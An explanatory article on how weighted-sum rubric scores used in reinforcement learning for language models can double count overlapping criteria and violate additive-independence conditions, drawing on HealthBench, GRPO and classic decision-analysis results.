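# Double counting and diminishing returns in weighted scores for training AI systems

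## How a weighted sum turns several criteria into one score

A weighted sum combines several ratings of one thing into a single score. Someone rates an option on a number of criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Public bodies use weighted sums to compare policy options, and buyers use them to score tenders. In recent years, developers of language models have started using them in training. One model writes a response, a second model checks it against a list of criteria, and the weighted verdicts are added to give a score. Training then pushes the first model towards responses that score higher.

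A weighted sum is simple, and anyone can see how much each criterion contributed to a score. But it gives sensible results only under certain conditions. If two criteria measure the same good feature, the sum counts that feature twice. The tenth improvement on a criterion also adds as much to the score as the first, even where it is worth very little, and each criterion's weight stays fixed even where the worth of one criterion depends on another. Decision analysts have known about these problems for decades. How far they apply to training AI systems is a newer and much less settled question.

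### Weights as exchange rates

With ratings x1 to xn on n criteria, and weights w1 to wn, the score is

S = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn

Take two responses to the same question, each with a rating between 0 and 1 for accuracy and another for clarity.

| Response | Accuracy (weight 5) | Clarity (weight 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 + 1.5 = 6.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.0 + 2.7 = 5.7 |

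Response A scores 0.3 higher than B. The weights set a rate of exchange between accuracy and clarity, which is not the same as ranking accuracy above clarity. B is 0.3 less accurate than A, which lowers its score by 1.5 points. To offset that, B would have to be 0.5 clearer than A, but it is only 0.4 clearer. In general, offsetting a loss of d on criterion i takes a gain of d·wi/wj on criterion j. Here the rate is 5/3, so offsetting each 0.1 of lost accuracy takes about 0.17 of added clarity.

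Which response wins depends only on the ratio of the weights. A would still win with weights of 50 and 30, or with 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1. If the weight on clarity rises from 3 to 3.75 while accuracy stays at 5, the two responses tie, and with any higher weight on clarity, B wins.

The rate also depends on the scales. If the rater marks clarity out of 10 instead of out of 1, its weight has to fall from 3 to 0.3 to keep the rate the same. For this reason, the British manual *Multi-criteria analysis* defines a weight as the relative value of a shift from the bottom of a criterion's scale to the top. The UK's Government Analysis Function recommends a procedure based on this idea, swing weighting, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). People imagine an option that scores worst on every criterion, choose the criterion they would most like to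 move from worst to best, and then rate the worst-to-best swing on each of the other criteria against that one.

The Government Analysis Function outright rejects the shortcut of asking people how important each criterion is to set weights. People may give safety an enormous weight because it sounds important, even when the best and worst available options hardly differ in safety. The intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES makes a related point in *Multi-Attribute Value Theory (MAVT)*, which says that weights should come from indifferences, meaning trades that leave a person no better and no worse off.

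A weighted sum trades criteria against each other at a fixed rate. If accuracy has a weight of 5, a 0.1 drop in accuracy lowers the score by 0.5 points, whether accuracy starts at 0.9 or 0.2 and whatever the ratings on other criteria. Treating the other ratings as irrelevant to this trade-off assumes preferential independence, the condition that people's preferences over some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. The fixed rate also makes the sum compensatory, meaning that enough success on one criterion can make up for failure on another.

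### Rubrics and signed points

A rubric usually replaces graded ratings with yes-or-no checks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, shows the basic design. For each medical or scientific prompt, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Another language model, the judge, then decided whether a response met each criterion. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of the rubric, which made scores from long and short rubrics comparable.

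Those weights are also exchange rates, although the researchers set them by hand from the labels. One Essential criterion is worth three and a third Optional ones, so a response that misses an Essential criterion but meets four extra Optional ones gets a higher score, because it loses 1.0 and gains 1.2.

Gunjal and colleagues phrased their pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which let them do without negative weights. Many other rubrics subtract points for bad behaviour. The standard reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, is then

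reward = clip(points earned ÷ positive points available, 0, 1)

Points earned include the deductions. "Clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Deductions can only lower the numerator, so the ratio never exceeds 1, and only the lower limit of 0 can change the score.

The best-known rubric with signed points is HealthBench, a test of medical conversation that OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, which 262 physicians developed. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1 as the judge (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

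Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, include a case from the harder part of the test. They work for the company whose medical assistant they were testing, though this case does not favour the product. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient has a joint bleed that will not stop, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor.

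| Criterion | Points | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The response earned −3 of 25 possible points, a ratio of −0.12. If it had also given the dose, it would have earned 5 points, or 0.2, still without telling anyone to call for help. HealthBench sets no minimum that a response must reach before its points count. *ClinConsensus* (2026) contrasts this with its own thresholded scoring.

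Accounts of HealthBench differ on whether the −0.12 is then clipped to 0. The pseudocode from Ravichandran and colleagues clips the score of every response, so the −0.12 becomes 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official protocol allows a single conversation to have a negative score and clips only the average over all conversations. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test for the Inspect evaluation software, does the same, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same method for the newer HealthBench Professional.

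Clipping negative scores to 0 before averaging changes the result. A model that scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another averages 0.4 with clipping and 0.2 without it. The effect is arguably worse in the standard training reward, which clips each response. A response at −0.12 and a much more harmful one at −0.6 both get a reward of 0, so the reward doesn't favor the milder failure.

A judge can also apply a rubric without a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues tried what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one overall mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall than their explicit weighted sum, which they describe as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. The weighted sum is still the most common choice, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

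### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning turns these scores into changes in the model. The usual algorithm for rubric rewards is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments one round began with a prompt, for which the model under training wrote 16 different responses. A judge checked them against the rubric, and each response received one reward. GRPO then compared the 16 rewards with one another. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the formula for the result, the advantage:

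advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how far a single step should move the model. *MatrixReward* (2026) explains that each response has one advantage, which the algorithm applies to every token in the response (tokens are the word fragments a model uses to build text).

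Suppose the judge gives graded ratings, and responses A and B from the earlier example are in a group with two weaker responses, C and D, which score 4.5 and 3.8. The four scores have an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.89.

| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | +1.12 |
| B | 5.7 | +0.79 |
| C | 4.5 | −0.56 |
| D | 3.8 | −1.35 |

Training therefore makes responses like B more likely, although B scores lower than A. If the group had contained only A and B, B's advantage would have been −1 and training would have made responses like it less likely. The algorithm also receives no breakdown by criterion, so it credits response A as a whole, for its muddled sentences as well as its correct facts. The model can learn which features tend to go with high totals only over many groups.

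Adding the same number to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages. Neither does multiplying every weight by the same positive factor, as long as clipping has no effect. Only the exchange rates between criteria then matter, as in a decision analyst's weighted sum.

If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore lists as its first design principle that rewards should vary whenever responses differ in quality. Rubrics help because a single right-or-wrong check allows two reward levels, whereas three yes-or-no criteria allow up to eight, or fewer if some combinations add up to the same total. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) presents this as the mathematical form of partial credit.

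Rewards can also come from a reward model, a network that scores each response with a single number. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. As Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each comparison combines every consideration into one choice, so it does not show which aspects of a response were right or wrong.

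A constitution is a document of principles, such as honesty or the avoidance of harm, that a developer uses to train or guide an AI system. It doesn't have to contain any numbers. Whether training involves a weighted sum depends on how the developer uses the document.

### Parts of quality, or evidence of it

There are two quite different reasons for adding up criteria, and the arithmetic looks the same for both.

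The criteria may be parts of what makes a response good. Accuracy and clarity fit this reading because a reader wants both, and a gain in either makes the response better. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adopts a version of this reading by modelling the true reward as a function of underlying criteria, and argues that a good model of that reward needs all of them. If the rubric omits a criterion, the score leaves out part of the response's value. On this reading, a weight is how much a gain on one criterion is worth relative to gains on the others, and swing weighting is the right way to find it.

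Alternatively, the criteria may be pieces of evidence about one underlying quality that can't be observed directly. In a chemistry exam, for example, each answer matters only as an imperfect sign of how much chemistry the student knows, and examiners add up the marks because the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose each verdict equals the true quality plus an independent error with variance σ². The average of M equally weighted verdicts then has an error variance of σ²/M, so averaging 16 verdicts cuts the typical error to a quarter of that of a single verdict.

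*Rubric-Grounded RL* contains a similar result for random errors in the scores on separate criteria. The criteria need not all measure the same thing, but the averaging works in the same way. Unequal weights weaken the effect. The standard formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted verdicts is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Two verdicts with weights 5 and 3 therefore cancel error only as well as 64/34, or about 1.9, equally weighted ones.

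When criteria are treated as evidence of an underlying quality, each weight should reflect how much a verdict on that criterion reveals about that quality. A reliable check on a minor point may therefore deserve more weight than an unreliable check on a central one. Asking how much of one criterion a person would give up for another doesn't help set these weights.

Double counting also has a different cause in each case. If the criteria are parts of quality, it happens when two of them reward the same valuable feature. A rubric that lists both "is clear" and "is easy to follow" may count clarity twice. Even a perfect judge would not fix this; someone has to rewrite the criteria or change the weights. If the criteria are evidence of quality, double counting happens when verdicts share an error. For example, if a confident tone misleads the judge on three criteria, the sum counts one mistake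 as three independent findings. Judging the criteria more independently might fix that without changing the rubric.

The same statistics can therefore call for opposite scoring decisions. Accuracy and clarity may rise and fall together across a set of responses because capable models are good at both. If they are separate parts of quality, the sum should count both. If they are two signs of one underlying ability, it matters a great deal whether the judge's errors on them are independent. Rubrics seldom make clear which reading is intended, and a single rubric may mix the two. In the haemophilia case, the 7 points for fluid resuscitation could reward a step that helps the patient, or they could treat that step as a sign of sound clinical reasoning.

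## When adding criteria is justified

A weighted sum trades criteria off at fixed rates, which doesn't suit every set of criteria. The correct dose, for example, is worth a great deal, but only if the drug is right. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria assume the criteria are independent, often implicitly. Between the late 1950s and the 1970s, economists, psychologists and decision analysts worked out the exact conditions a sum requires. Ranking outcomes that are certain requires a weaker condition than comparing gambles.

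### Ranking certain outcomes

Suppose two responses have equally good tone, and a reader prefers the first because its greater accuracy outweighs its poorer clarity. If both had equally bad tone instead, the reader should still prefer the first. Mutual preferential independence requires that whenever two options have the same ratings on any group of criteria, those shared ratings must not affect which option is preferred.

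Checking criteria one at a time does not show that their scores can be added. A reader may always want more accuracy and more clarity, yet give up more accuracy for the same gain in clarity in a long response than in a short one. Each criterion passes on its own, but a sum can't represent these preferences because its trade-off between accuracy and clarity doesn't depend on length.

Where the condition holds, the reader's ranking usually fits an additive value function:

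V = v1(x1) + v2(x2) + ... + vn(xn)

Each function v converts the rating on one criterion into value, and the reader prefers whichever option has the higher V. Debreu (1960) proved a theorem to this effect in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, assuming that ratings vary without gaps and that preferences change continuously with them. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky replaced these assumptions with algebraic ones in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Wakker (1988) prefers the algebraic approach in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*.

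Bouyssou and Pirlot state the algebraic version in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. If at least three criteria affect the person's preferences, and two technical conditions hold, an additive value function exists if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive and mutually preferentially independent. The functions for the individual criteria are then unique up to adding a constant to each and multiplying them all by the same positive number.

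One technical condition, restricted solvability, requires that if one rating on a criterion makes an option better than a rival and another rating makes it worse, some rating in between makes the two equally good. The other, the Archimedean condition, requires that enough small steps of equal value add up to cross any gap between two ratings. A person who would give up no safety for any gain in clarity, however large, violates restricted solvability, because no trade between the two leaves that person indifferent.

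Analysts can build the functions by asking a person which trades they consider even. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues imagine an interview with Thierry, a student choosing a used sports car. The interviewer asks how quickly a €17,500 car would have to cover a kilometre from rest to be as attractive as a €16,500 car that takes 29.5 seconds. Thierry answers 29.2 seconds. The interviewer then asks the same question about a €16,500 car that takes 29.2 seconds, and continues from each new answer. Thierry replies 28.9, 28.7, 28.5, 28.3 and 28.1. Each of the six improvements offsets the same €1,000, so they have equal value to him, although the first two are 0.3 seconds and the other four are 0.2.

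Thierry's answers therefore fit a sum of values, but not a weighted sum of euros and seconds. Besides additivity, a weighted sum requires each rating to be proportional to value. Bouyssou and colleagues list this linearity as a condition separate from preferential independence. Yes-or-no criteria meet it automatically, because each has only two levels and its weight is the difference in value between them.

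### Where independence is not enough

Preferential independence is a weaker requirement when there are only two criteria, because holding one fixed leaves only the other to vary, so there are no trade-offs to compare. The theorem then needs an extra condition, named after Gerhard Thomsen. If (x1, x2) is exactly as good as (y1, y2), and (y1, z2) is exactly as good as (z1, x2), then (x1, z2) must be exactly as good as (z1, y2). Any additive score satisfies this condition, because when the first two equalities are written in terms of v1 and v2 and added, v1(y1) and v2(x2) cancel, which leaves the third.

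Independence can also fall short when each criterion has only a few levels, because solvability then fails. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options that shows this. With accuracy and clarity as the two criteria, and 1 as the best rank, it looks like this:

| | High clarity | Medium clarity | Low clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium accuracy | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Low accuracy | 6 | 7 | 9 |

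More accuracy always improves the rank, and so does more clarity, so the ranking is preferentially independent. But no values for the six levels can be added to reproduce it. Medium accuracy with high clarity ranks second and high accuracy with medium clarity ranks third, so the first pair must have the higher sum. Similarly, low accuracy with medium clarity ranks seventh and medium accuracy with low clarity ranks eighth, so the seventh-ranked pair must have the higher sum. If we add these two inequalities and cancel the shared terms, low accuracy with high clarity must have a higher sum than high accuracy with low clarity. But in the table, low accuracy with high clarity ranks sixth and high accuracy with low clarity ranks fourth.

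Rubrics of yes-or-no checks belong to this finite case. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959, in work on ranking events by probability, that independence guarantees a suitable set of weights for up to four yes-or-no items but not for five. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used all had more than five items. A panel of experts could therefore pass every independence test and still have preferences that no set of weights reproduces. Linear programming provides a practical check. Each stated preference is a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and the method either finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist.

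### Choices that involve chance

Different scores can rank outcomes the same way when those outcomes are certain. For example, the product of two positive ratings gives exactly the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. When outcomes are uncertain, the two scores can lead to different choices.

When there are two criteria, a simple way to test Fishburn's condition for gambles, now usually called additive independence, is to ask a person to compare two coin tosses.

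| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched toss | good, good | bad, bad |
| Mixed toss | good, bad | bad, good |

Both tosses give each criterion an even chance of being good. They differ only in which results come together. The criteria are additively independent if the person is indifferent between the tosses, whichever levels stand for "good" and "bad". For someone who maximises expected utility, indifference means

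u(good, good) + u(bad, bad) = u(good, bad) + u(bad, good)

which rearranges to

u(good, good) − u(bad, good) = u(good, bad) − u(bad, bad)

Fishburn proved that utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each of any number of criteria, if improving one criterion adds the same utility whatever happens on the others. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) brought this condition into decision analysis, along with weaker ones that allow multiplicative terms.

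In the drug and dose case, the matched toss gives a correct prescription half the time and the mixed toss never does. Almost anyone would choose the matched toss, so adding the two criteria is wrong here. People prefer the mixed toss when either criterion can substitute for the other. Suppose a response could include two warnings, and either one alone would be enough to get the patient to go to hospital. The mixed toss always includes one of them, while the matched toss omits both half the time.

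The product of two ratings also fails the test, although it satisfies preferential independence. If each rating is either 1 or 3, the average product is 5 for the matched toss (half of 9 plus half of 1) and 3 for the mixed toss.

This matters for reinforcement learning, which aims to raise the average reward over a distribution of responses. Checking that the score ranks responses correctly is therefore not enough. Replacing every reward with its logarithm would leave the order unchanged, but it would change the responses' advantages and could change which distribution training favours.

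### Correlated criteria

Bouyssou and colleagues say that an analyst may keep strongly correlated criteria and sum them, as long as they are preferentially independent. Criteria are correlated when the available options that do well on one tend to do well on another, whereas preferential dependence concerns what someone wants. Correlation alone is therefore not a reason to reject a sum, although critics sometimes treat it as one.

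For example, Thierry's criteria for comparing 14 cars include the time a car takes to cover a kilometre from rest and the time it takes in fifth gear from 40 km/h. Calculated from the book's figures, the correlation between the two times is about 0.47, partly because a powerful engine helps with both. But Thierry wants fast acceleration for racing and good pick-up for driving in town, and a car tuned for competition may have one without the other. If the value he places on better pick-up doesn't depend on the acceleration, he should count both in full.

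A weighted sum can also fail when the criteria are uncorrelated. A restaurant offers four set menus, which pair beef or fish with red or white wine. Each dish comes once with each wine, so the correlation between dish and wine is zero. But no sum can represent the preferences of a diner who wants red with beef and white with fish, an example that decision analysts often use, because red would have to be worth more than white for the beef menus and less than white for the fish menus.

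According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame such failures on badly structured criteria, and rewriting the criteria can remove the failures. For example, the single criterion "the wine suits the dish" solves the diner's problem. A rubric writer could likewise replace separate checks for drug and dose with one check that the response gives the right drug at the right dose. A response with the right drug but the wrong dose would then get no credit, which may or may not be what the writer wants.

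### Harsanyi's argument for sums

Ethics offers a more ambitious argument for adding. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered an observer who evaluates outcomes on behalf of a group of people. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory, and that the observer's do too. He added a Pareto condition, which says that if every member of the group is indifferent between two gambles, the observer is indifferent as well. From these assumptions he derived that the observer's utility W is a linear combination of the members' utilities:

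W = a1·U1 + a2·U2 + ... + an·Un + c

Under the Pareto condition, W depends only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities and, under expected utility theory, gives the observer the average of the two values of W. The same holds for other odds, with the averages weighted by probability. Because W preserves these averages, it must be linear in the members' utilities.

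The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A stronger Pareto condition makes them positive, but choosing their sizes requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

Replacing people with criteria in Harsanyi's argument makes it circular, because the Pareto condition then amounts to additive independence, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. For criteria, the condition would require an evaluator to be indifferent between two gambles whenever each criterion, taken alone, does equally well in both. That is true of the matched and mixed tosses, so the evaluator would have to be indifferent between getting a correct prescription half the time and never getting one.

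The condition is much more plausible for people than for criteria. If nobody in the group minds which gamble goes ahead, the observer seems to have no reason to mind on their behalf. A criterion has no interests, but the reader does and may care a great deal about how the criteria combine. Egalitarians can object to the condition even for people. They may prefer a toss in which two people both do well or both do badly to one in which exactly one of them loses, although each person has the same odds in both. Harsanyi's theorem is most relevant to AI scoring when the terms in a sum are the interests of different people, for instance when a score combines a response's value to several groups of users.

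### The claim that only sums are valid

In a recent preprint, *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) goes further than any of these theorems and claims that linear aggregation is the only admissible kind. The argument builds on the work of Jonathan Barzilai, who holds that preference ratings have no true zero, so only differences between ratings, and ratios of those differences, are meaningful. Wolfert's score is a weighted sum of z-scores, which are calculated for each criterion by subtracting the average rating over all the options and dividing by the standard deviation.

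The point about zeros is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out other forms. One of Wolfert's four axioms already states that non-linear aggregation is not meaningful, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Without that part of the axiom, interactions are possible. For example, moving the zero or changing the unit of x in the score 2x + 3y + 4xy changes only the coefficients and a constant. Whether the xy term belongs in the score depends on people's preferences, which the coin tosses can reveal.

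The z-scores create another problem because they depend on which options are on the list. Wolfert's first example compares four designs on functionality, footprint and cost, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and ranks them A1, A2, A3, A4. Removing A2 and recalculating the z-scores gives A4 a score of −0.36 and A3 a score of −0.43, so A4 overtakes A3 even though the weights and both designs' ratings are unchanged.

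Older methods have a similar fault. Lund (1994), in *Utility Theory Violations by Multi-Criteria Hierarchical Weighting Methods*, examined procedures that divide each rating by the total over all the options. In one of his examples, changing the ratings of a third, clearly inferior option changes which of the other two wins. GRPO also standardises, but only after adding up the criteria, so this doesn't change the order of the responses within a group.

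### Why crude sums often work

Many scoring systems violate the exact conditions and still give useful results. One explanation is that the options differ only a little. Lund points out that a linear sum is the first-order approximation to a general utility function near the present state. With two criteria,

change in U ≈ b1·(change in x1) + b2·(change in x2)

where b1 and b2 are the rates at which utility rises with each criterion at the starting point. Curvature and interaction enter only through squares and products of the changes. If every change is a tenth as large, the linear part shrinks tenfold and the second-order part a hundredfold. The weights suit only the neighbourhood in which someone set them, however, and a large improvement can leave that neighbourhood.

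There is also a well-known body of evidence from prediction, where the criteria are signs of some outcome. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) compared linear models with fitted weights, equal weights and random weights. They standardised the predictors and chose the sign of each weight in advance, so that a higher score always pointed towards the outcome. Dawes reported these correlations between prediction and outcome in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979):

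| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, cross-validated | Fitted weights, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 graduate students, 10 predictors) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 graduate students, 3 predictors) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

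The cross-validated figures are the fair comparison, since they come from cases that were not used to fit the weights. Equal weights did better than fitted ones for both groups of students, where the samples were small and the regression partly fitted noise. Equal weights did clearly worse for the psychiatric patients, where there was enough data to estimate the weights well.

Wainer (1976) gave a mathematical reason in an article subtitled *It Don't Make No Nevermind*. Take standardised, uncorrelated predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and give each a weight of 0.5 instead. The expected loss works out at 1/48 of the outcome's variance per predictor, or about 6 percentage points for three predictors. (Wainer's published bound was half that, but 1/48 is the variance of a uniform distribution of this width.)

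The result depends on how the criteria are related across the options. With two standardised criteria, for example, this relationship affects how a sum with weights of 5 and 3 compares to a sum with equal weights.

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two sums |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.97 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 |
| −0.9 | 0.68 |

Weights hardly matter when the criteria rise and fall together, but they matter much more when a gain on one usually comes with a loss on another. Such trade-offs are common on a shortlist, because whoever drew it up has already removed the options that were poor on everything.

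Two scores can be highly correlated and still rank different options first. Lund generated 1,000 random problems for each of twelve combinations of options and criteria, and compared a direct linear sum with the method that divides ratings by their totals. The two methods ranked different options first in 4.3% to 13.3% of the problems, and did so more often when there were more criteria. Lund didn't measure how much worse the wrong choice was, so it may have been only slightly worse in many of these problems.

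A weighted sum can be accurate even when the criteria interact somewhat. In a 1961 experiment that Dawes and Corrigan reanalysed, Yntema and Torgerson gave ellipses an artificial worth of ij + ik + jk, where i, j and k were the levels of three visible features. How much each feature added depended on the other two, yet an equally weighted sum correlated with the true worth at 0.97. This was partly because raising any feature raised the worth, whatever the levels of the other two. If a response has value only when it meets all three of its yes-or-no criteria, and all eight combinations are equally common, the correlation between the sum and the value falls to about 0.65.

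Training a model on a weighted sum pushes it to produce responses that raise that sum. The options in these studies were not produced to score well. Dawes's patients did not tailor their test profiles to an equally weighted sum, and Lund drew his options at random. We would therefore need further evidence to apply the findings on equal weights to a model trained this way.

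## Overlapping criteria that credit the same feature twice

Response A beat response B 6.0 to 5.7 when the score had two criteria, accuracy (weight 5) and clarity (weight 3). Suppose someone adds a third criterion, "easy to follow", also with a weight of 3. The judge takes it to mean the same as clarity and gives each response the same rating on it as on clarity.

| Response | Accuracy (weight 5) | Clarity (weight 3) | Easy to follow (weight 3) | Score |
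|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 8.4 |

B now wins by 0.9, although neither response has changed and nobody decided that clarity should matter more. The new criterion raised the total weight on clarity to 6, so about 0.08 of added clarity now offsets each 0.1 of lost accuracy, down from 0.17. Any duplicate with a weight above 0.75 would have put B ahead, because the two responses tie when clarity's total weight is 3.75. Dividing by the total weight, as many rubric rewards do, doesn't change which response wins, because it divides both scores by 11.

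In general, a feature's total weight is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that credit it. When criteria overlap only in part, the excess is the value of what they share. Suppose "well written" is worth 3 points, 2 for plain wording and 1 for short sentences, while "easy to follow" is also worth 3 points, 1 for short sentences and 2 for a logical order. A response with all three features gets 6 points, but the features are worth only 5. The inclusion-exclusion formula removes the difference:

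value of both = value of the first + value of the second − value of what they share

Here that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With three criteria, the formula subtracts what each pair shares and adds back what all three share. The full formula has a term for every combination of criteria, so 7 criteria need 127 terms and 20 need more than a million. It is usually easier to list the features themselves and give each one a single weight. The corrected score is also no longer a weighted sum, because the deduction applies only when a response meets both criteria. The Choquet integral, which a later section explains, can include such terms.

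### Duplicates, parts, means and prerequisites

Related criteria don't always double count. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) used experts' critiques of 85 rubrics to help identify nine rubric faults. One is redundancy, for which their paper, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, gives two tests. Under the additional-signal test, separate criteria are redundant if they reward the same property again instead of revealing different things about a response. Under the remove-one test, a criterion is redundant if deleting it would change only how the rubric allocates points, not what it evaluates.

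| Relation | Example | Double counting? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" | Yes |
| One criterion contains another | "Medically accurate" and "gives the right dose" | Yes, for the dose, if accuracy has a graded rating |
| A means beside its end | "Uses short sentences" and "easy to understand" | Yes, unless the means also has value of its own |
| A prerequisite beside what it enables | "Code compiles" and "code passes its tests" | No, if each weight covers only the added value |

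Overlap is easy to fix when the criteria are duplicates. One of Aich and colleagues' examples of a faulty rubric gives an essay 5 points for clear writing, 5 for clarity of prose and 5 for being easy to understand. Deleting any two would not change the evaluation.

When one criterion contains another, the remove-one test gives different results for the two. If a graded rating for medical accuracy already covers the dose, deleting the separate dose criterion changes only the points, but deleting the accuracy rating leaves every other medical fact unchecked. If someone added the dose criterion on purpose because a wrong dose is especially dangerous, having one criterion for the dose and another for "all other medical facts" is clearer, because the weight on the dose then appears in one place.

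Listing a means beside the end it serves causes more trouble. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to list fundamental objectives, which describe what people need, not how to achieve it. In its guide's example of a crisis training centre, "maximise training capacity" may have indoor and outdoor capacity beneath it, because the objective applies in both places. It should not have "maximise number of trainers", because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity. A centre that gained capacity by hiring would get credit for both the trainers and the capacity, while one that gained the same capacity through better scheduling would get credit only once. A centre that hired trainers but had no rooms for them would get credit even though its capacity had not increased.

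A feature that helps meet one criterion can also be valuable for another reason. Citations, for example, may encourage a writer to check facts, and they also let the reader verify them. If a rubric already rewards accuracy, the weight on citations should cover only their value in helping the reader verify facts.

Prerequisites are different, according to Aich and colleagues, because they measure something distinct. A program that compiles but fails its tests differs from one that doesn't compile, and deleting either criterion would hide part of that difference. But prerequisites can still be double counted, depending on the weights. If compiling earns 2 points and passing the tests earns 5, a program that passes gets 7 points, because it must also compile. That total is right if the writer meant passing to be worth 5 points more than merely compiling. If the writer meant a working program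 to be worth 5 points altogether, the score is 2 points too high.

The haemophilia case from HealthBench has this structure. Its rubric awards 10 points for telling the user early on to call for help and deducts 10 for never saying so. A response that gives the advice late scores zero on both criteria. Early advice is therefore worth 20 points more than none, in a rubric with only 25 positive points. The physicians may have intended this, but it would be double counting if whoever set each figure meant 10 points to cover the whole difference between early advice and none.

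Software can find some of this overlap. Aich and colleagues had a language model paraphrase half the criteria in each of 60 rubrics written by human experts, then added the paraphrases to the rubrics. If all the criteria have equal weights, this raises the repeated half's share of the total from one half to two thirds. A score based on the similarity between pairs of criteria responded to this fault but to none of the seven others they introduced in the same way. Paraphrases are the easiest kind of overlap for such a score to find, however. It may miss the overlap between a means and its end, which can be described in very different words, and it may flag criteria that have similar wording but check different things.

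### Splitting a criterion into parts

A list can give one consideration too much weight even if no two criteria overlap. Suppose someone replaces clarity with "plain wording" and "logical order". If clarity has only these two parts, their weights should add up to the 3 that clarity had. People often fail to keep the total constant, which decision analysts call the splitting bias.

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the criteria in value trees, diagrams that divide a decision into objectives and the objectives into criteria. Every tree had three objectives and a total of three, four, five or six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, although it was somewhat smaller when the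 researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgements. Weber and colleagues suggested that spelling out an objective brings it to mind more easily.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, proposed another mechanism, in which people start by weighting all the items equally and then adjust towards their real weights, but not far enough. Suppose a person's real weights are 0.625 for accuracy and 0.375 for clarity, as in the example, and they always move two thirds of the way from equal weights to the real ones.

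| List | Weight on accuracy | Total weight on clarity | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weights | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Accuracy and clarity | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.733 | 0.725 |
| Accuracy, plain wording and logical order | 0.528 | 0.472 | 0.711 | 0.742 |

(The last row assumes that each response's ratings for wording and order both equal its rating for clarity.) Splitting clarity in two makes B win, even though the person's values haven't changed. Jacobi and Hobbs used their model to estimate such biases and correct for them.

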